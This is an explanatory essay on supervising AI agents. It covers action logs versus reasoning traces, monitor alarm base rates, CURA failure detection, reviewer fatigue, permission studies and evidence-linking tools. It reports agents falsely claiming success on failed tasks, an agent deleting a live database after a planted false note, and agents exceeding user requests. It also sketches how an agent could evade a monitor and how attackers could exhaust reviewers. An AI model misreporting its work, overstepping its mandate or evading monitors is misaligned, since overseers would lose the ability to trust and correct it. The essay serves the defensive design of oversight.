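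Sometimes the reasoning did contain the necessary evidence. Two other agents noted that a box for sharing information was already ticked, and left it ticked because the task didn't require changing it. An attentive reader could have stepped in at that point, but a summary such as "completed the form" would have hidden the problem.

Outsiders can distort both the trace and the summary by influencing what the agent believes before it writes them. The log records what the agent clicked regardless of what it believed, but a misleading website can still make an entry look harmless. For example, the entry "Clicked Continue" doesn't show that the button also started a subscription.

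### The log as an independent record

The sources of distortion affect each layer differently:

| Layer | Training | The company | The agent | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Less informative if graders read it, and sometimes even if they don't | Often hides it | Writes it | Can plant false beliefs that appear in it |
| Summary by a second model | Inherits gaps from the trace | Chooses the summarizer and its instructions | Supplies the text to condense | Same false beliefs, with less context |
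| Self-report | Direct pressure to please the reader | Can set its length and style | Writes it for the reader | Same false beliefs |
| Action log | Changes what the agent does, not what the harness records | Can hide or condense it | Chooses the actions but not the wording | Can give things misleading names |

The action log is the hardest layer for the agent to manipulate, as long as the agent has no permission to edit the log or change how the harness keeps it. Without that restriction, the log is no more independent than a self-report.

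It is also the layer that reveals the least about intent, which is one reason monitors catch more when they can read the reasoning too. Reading a log one line at a time can also hide a pattern. OpenAI notes, in an account of its work on long-running models, that every step can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the result.

In the database case, the log entry for the deletion would be the same whether the agent had made an honest mistake or had believed a false note from an outsider. The developer can stop the deletion without knowing which it was, as long as she knows that the command targets the live server. She can see that before the command runs if the harness holds it and displays its exact text. That text is as hard to misrepresent as the log because it is what the harness will execute, so it protects her better than the agent's description of the command would.

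Intent matters when she decides whether to let the agent continue. An honest mistake may need only a corrected server address, while a false note could mislead the agent again on its next attempt. She needs the trace to make that decision, if the company lets her see it, and she has time to read it once the agent is stopped.

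## Can software read the raw record and call a person only when needed?

If the harness held every command until the developer had read its exact text, she would spend her day approving commands. The usual compromise is a monitor that reads the whole trace and log faster than she could and alerts her only when something looks wrong. The alarm gets her attention quickly and links to the part of the raw record that triggered it.

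### From a line in the log to a decision

A full version of this arrangement has six steps:

1. The harness records the agent's reasoning and the command it wants to run.
2. The monitor scores them. It may be a fixed rule, such as a check of the server address against a list of live systems, or a statistical program, or another language model.
3. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises a flag.
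4. The harness holds the command.
5. The screen shows the alarm, the exact command and a link to the evidence.
6. The person allows the command, stops it or corrects the agent.

In the database case, the 11 seconds between the line that revealed the problem and the deletion would be enough for a fast model to raise an alarm and for the developer to press a pause button, even if the harness skipped step 4. She could then find out what was wrong. But she would have to be free at that moment and believe the alarm.

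### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real. Reviewing all 109 at two minutes each takes 3 hours and 38 minutes. Over an eight-hour day, nearly half of new alarms would arrive while the reviewer was still busy with an earlier one.

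The general formula is

*share of alarms that are real* = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where *π* is the share of actions that are harmful, *r* is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of harmless actions that it flags. With *π* at 0.1% and *r* at 90%, nearly everything depends on *f*:

| Harmless actions flagged | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Alarms that are real | Review time |
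|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 9 | 2% | 17 h |
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 8% | 3 h 38 min |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 47% | 38 min |
| 0.01% | 1 | 9 | 90% | 20 min |

Published test results can hide this problem because test sets contain a far higher share of failures than ordinary work does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 97 to 99% of one detector's flags were correct, on a set where 87% of the runs had failed. At a setting where the detector catches 63% of failures and flags 10% of good runs, only 25% of its flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. The paper recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle.

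Detectors of hijacked agents (agents that follow an outsider's instructions) have the same difficulty. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) scores an attacked run above a harmless one 88% of the time. If 2% of runs were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, the rate in the invented company, only one alert in 250 would be true.

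### What CURA catches

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) describe an alarm system for agents that operate a desktop computer. They tested it on an agent that attempted 361 tasks, fully solved 290 and failed 71. The agent never reported that it had failed. In 64 of the failures it ended by claiming success, in six it ran out of steps, and in one a content filter stopped it.

The reasoning traces often contained signs of trouble that were missing from the closing message. In one failed run, the agent wrote that it had been going in circles and then reported the task as done. Such phrases appeared in 83% of failed runs but also in 45% of successful ones, so a monitor can't simply raise an alarm whenever it finds one.

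CURA instead combines six signals into a score, *S*, at every step. They include how often the recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working", how much the agent writes, and how far the timing and the screen depart from those in successful runs. It then keeps a running total:

*W*(now) = max(0, *W*(previous step) + *S* − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when *W* reaches a threshold, which is 16.97 at the setting used for the main results. If every step scores 1.5, *W* rises by 1 each time and the alarm goes off at the 17th step. A single unusual step that scores 5 adds only 4.5, and ordinary steps then bring *W* back down.

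Kumar and colleagues set the alarm threshold using successful runs they had kept aside. If future runs resemble those, their method guarantees with 95% confidence that no more than a chosen share of successful runs will set off the alarm. It does not guarantee that the alarm will catch any particular share of failures.

| Promised limit on false alarms | Actual false alarms | Failures caught | Median warning before the run ended |
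|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

At the middle setting, CURA caught about 30 of the 71 failures and raised false alarms in about 19 of the 290 successes, so roughly six alarms in ten were real. The ratio is this good partly because the agent failed a fifth of its tasks. With the same detection and false alarm rates, about one alarm in 16 would be real for an agent that failed 1% of its tasks.

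An alarm that only counts how much the agent has written caught 34% of failures at the middle setting, compared with 41% for CURA on unseen runs. At the strictest setting, the simpler alarm did slightly better than CURA.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 5, responded to these alarms instead of a person. It read the task, the plan, the recent steps and the screen, then gave the agent a short correction or made it plan again. In reruns of 70 failed tasks at the loosest setting, the alarm went off in 38, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. The same number succeeded when Opus 5 planned all 70 from the start. Some of these tasks might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. False alarms also did damage. When the researchers reran 46 successful tasks that CURA had flagged, eight failed.

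CURA works best when the agent struggles for a long time before failing. At the middle setting, it caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications, 22% in browser tasks, and none in document or media-player tasks, where the agent usually finished quickly and was confidently wrong. In one document task, the agent perfectly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions, and nothing in its behaviour looked unusual. The database case is the same sort of failure, so CURA would probably miss it.

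### What happens when the reviewer gets tired?

The review times above assume that the hundredth alarm gets as much attention as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens if it doesn't. In the simulation, a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* requests, and then becomes less reliable:

*reliability* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*)) once the number of requests, *n*, exceeds *C*

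A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is down to 50% by the 50th request and reaches the floor of 20% at the 65th. Turan combined this decline with a language model's risk scores for 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%. When it sent even fewer, the share rose again because the system let more dangerous actions run without asking.

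Under the same model, false alarms in the invented company do more harm than wasting hours. If the 9 real alarms are spread evenly among 109, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 recognises about 5 of them. A stricter monitor that flags only 7 harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones raises 17 alarms. The reviewer recognises all 7 real ones, so the company stops more harmful actions even though the monitor flags fewer of them.

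An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose by burying one malicious command among routine ones. In Turan's simulation, a system that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious command through 40% of the time after 50 routine ones. A system that sent 26% reached that rate only after about 100.

These results depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and did not measure, though research on operators supports its general direction. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory* describes how heavy alarm loads in nuclear control rooms, particularly those with many false alarms, make critical alarms harder to recognise. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to notice their own fatigue, which would raise *C* without changing the monitor.

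### Do people stop what the monitor shows them?

Even with a good filter, a person still has to take the last step. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Ting Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

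The first group approved or refused every action. In the second, a model let some actions run and passed the rest to the person. The third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Every action | Model chooses | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
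| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the system asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The model-chosen requests are the closest match to a monitor, and the model did this job unusually well. It asked people about all seven unrequested actions and only three others, so 70% of its alarms were real. People still approved nearly half of the unrequested actions. The requests described each action in plain words but didn't warn that it went beyond the task. An alarm that included that warning might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test one.

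The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people avoided committing themselves and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, they had personally approved 133. It isn't clear why this group approved so many. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Some of the difference may also come from recruitment, since Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment had ended. Not every approval was a serious mistake. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

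Software could also call a person when the model's confidence is low. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, and passing low-confidence questions to people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, and the confidence scores didn't identify those questions well. On questions about detecting deception, confidence was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

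Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, where it was wrong. In a later experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. They overrode good advice in 20.8% of all trials and bad advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

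People did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where they reviewed court cases with an assistant that gave a recommendation on each legal requirement. They caught most of its mistakes and generally outperformed both the assistant alone and people working without it. They may have done better because checking a document against one stated requirement is a narrower job than deciding whether an agent's action is acceptable.

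### Grading the alarms

An alarm can also show how likely it is to be real. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), tested this with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated chemical orders while an alarm system checked containers for faults. After each alert they had five seconds to decide, from the alert alone, whether to repair the container.

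All three versions of the system raised 68 alerts for every 100 containers, and differed only in how they labelled them:

| System | Alerts and share that were real | Alerts that people acted on |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of alarm | 68 red (43%) | 38 |
| Two grades | 16 red (88%), 52 yellow (29%) | 16 red, 12 yellow |
| Three grades | 16 red (88%), 18 amber (50%), 34 yellow (18%) | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow |

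With only one kind of alarm, people ignored almost half of the alerts, an instance of the "cry wolf" effect. With graded alarms, they acted on every red alert and made fewer wrong decisions overall because they made fewer needless repairs. They did not reliably let fewer faulty containers through, because many of the faults set off yellow alerts, which people had learned to ignore.

Wiczorek and colleagues point out that people with three grades may have treated yellow as green. In that case, the benefit came from a better threshold, and a single alarm set at the yellow level would have worked just as well.

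Grading the alarms would save the developer a lot of time, but some harmful actions could go unreviewed. Suppose the monitor in the invented company marks 12 of its 109 alarms red, and 6 of those are real. Reviewing only the red alarms would take 24 minutes instead of more than three and a half hours, but nobody would look at the 3 harmful actions among the other 97. Alarms were also more likely to be right in the plant experiment than they would be in agent supervision, because 30% of the plant's containers were faulty and harmful agent actions would be rarer.

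Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey report in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* that giving operators information to check alarms against also helps counter the cry-wolf effect. For an agent's supervisor, this information is the raw record.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

A bare link to a 1,500-word trace would leave the developer searching for the line that matters. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that maps a coding agent's session. Ordinary software copies the messages, commands and results without interpreting them. A language model then groups these records into steps and draws labelled links between them, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can follow the links from a claim in the agent's report back to the file, test or command behind it.

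In one of the two examples, the agent added a function to a software library and ran tests, which passed. It then noticed an unhandled case, fixed it and ran a second set of tests. The final report mentioned one passing run, while the map showed which tests had covered which behaviour. In the database case, a similar map could link "cleaned up test data" to the delete command and its server address, and show that no check had confirmed it was test data.

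A model generates the links, so they may be wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original records one click away and treat the map as an aid to review. They have not tested whether the map helps people find errors.

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) ran such a test in *HANSEL*, for agents that browse the web. They went through 96 agent runs by hand and found that only a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. Their tool picks out the web pages that matter and reopens them live, with the agent's search terms and filters in place. If the agent looked for flats in the wrong town, the user can see the town in the search box and change it.

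Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong. HANSEL made them faster. When they reached the right answer, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 with ordinary source links. They dealt correctly with 68% of the wrong answers using HANSEL and 61% using the links, but that difference could easily be chance, so HANSEL hasn't yet been shown to make people better at catching mistakes. It also missed about one in seven of the relevant pages, and a user who trusts its selection has little reason to look for the others.

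### The alarm is a processed explanation too

A supervisor who waits for alarms sees only what somebody set the monitor to detect. The link to the raw record lets her check whether an alarm is false, but she never receives that link when the monitor misses an action.

How much she can conclude from the monitor's silence depends on its accuracy, which she can't judge from a silent screen. In the invented company, one action in 1,000 is harmful. If a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions raises no alarm, the chance that the action is harmful falls to about one in 9,900. With the detection and false-alarm rates that CURA achieved at its middle setting, it falls only to about one in 1,600.

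The best reply is that without a monitor, most of the record would go unread. Reviewing 10,000 actions a day at two minutes each would take 333 hours, or about 42 people working full time, and tired people miss things too.

Using several monitors can also reduce the number of harmful actions missed. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 1%, though with up to twice as many false alarms. Two language models that read the same misleading trace would probably miss the same harmful actions, so the second monitor should use different evidence. In the database case, a rule that compares the server address with a list of live systems would catch the deletion however confident the agent's reasoning sounded, as long as the list was up to date.

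Some monitors will also get worse if the agent learns to evade them. An agent could evade CURA by keeping its runs short and leaving out phrases such as "not working". Kumar and colleagues advise developers never to train an agent against its monitor.

A company can measure what its monitor misses by having a person check random unflagged actions, but this is slow. If the monitor leaves about 9,900 actions a day unflagged and one of them is harmful, a person who inspects 100 of them a day will come across a harmful one about every 99 days. It is faster to plant 50 known harmful actions in a copy of the system and count how many the monitor misses. That takes an afternoon, but it only tests for the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.
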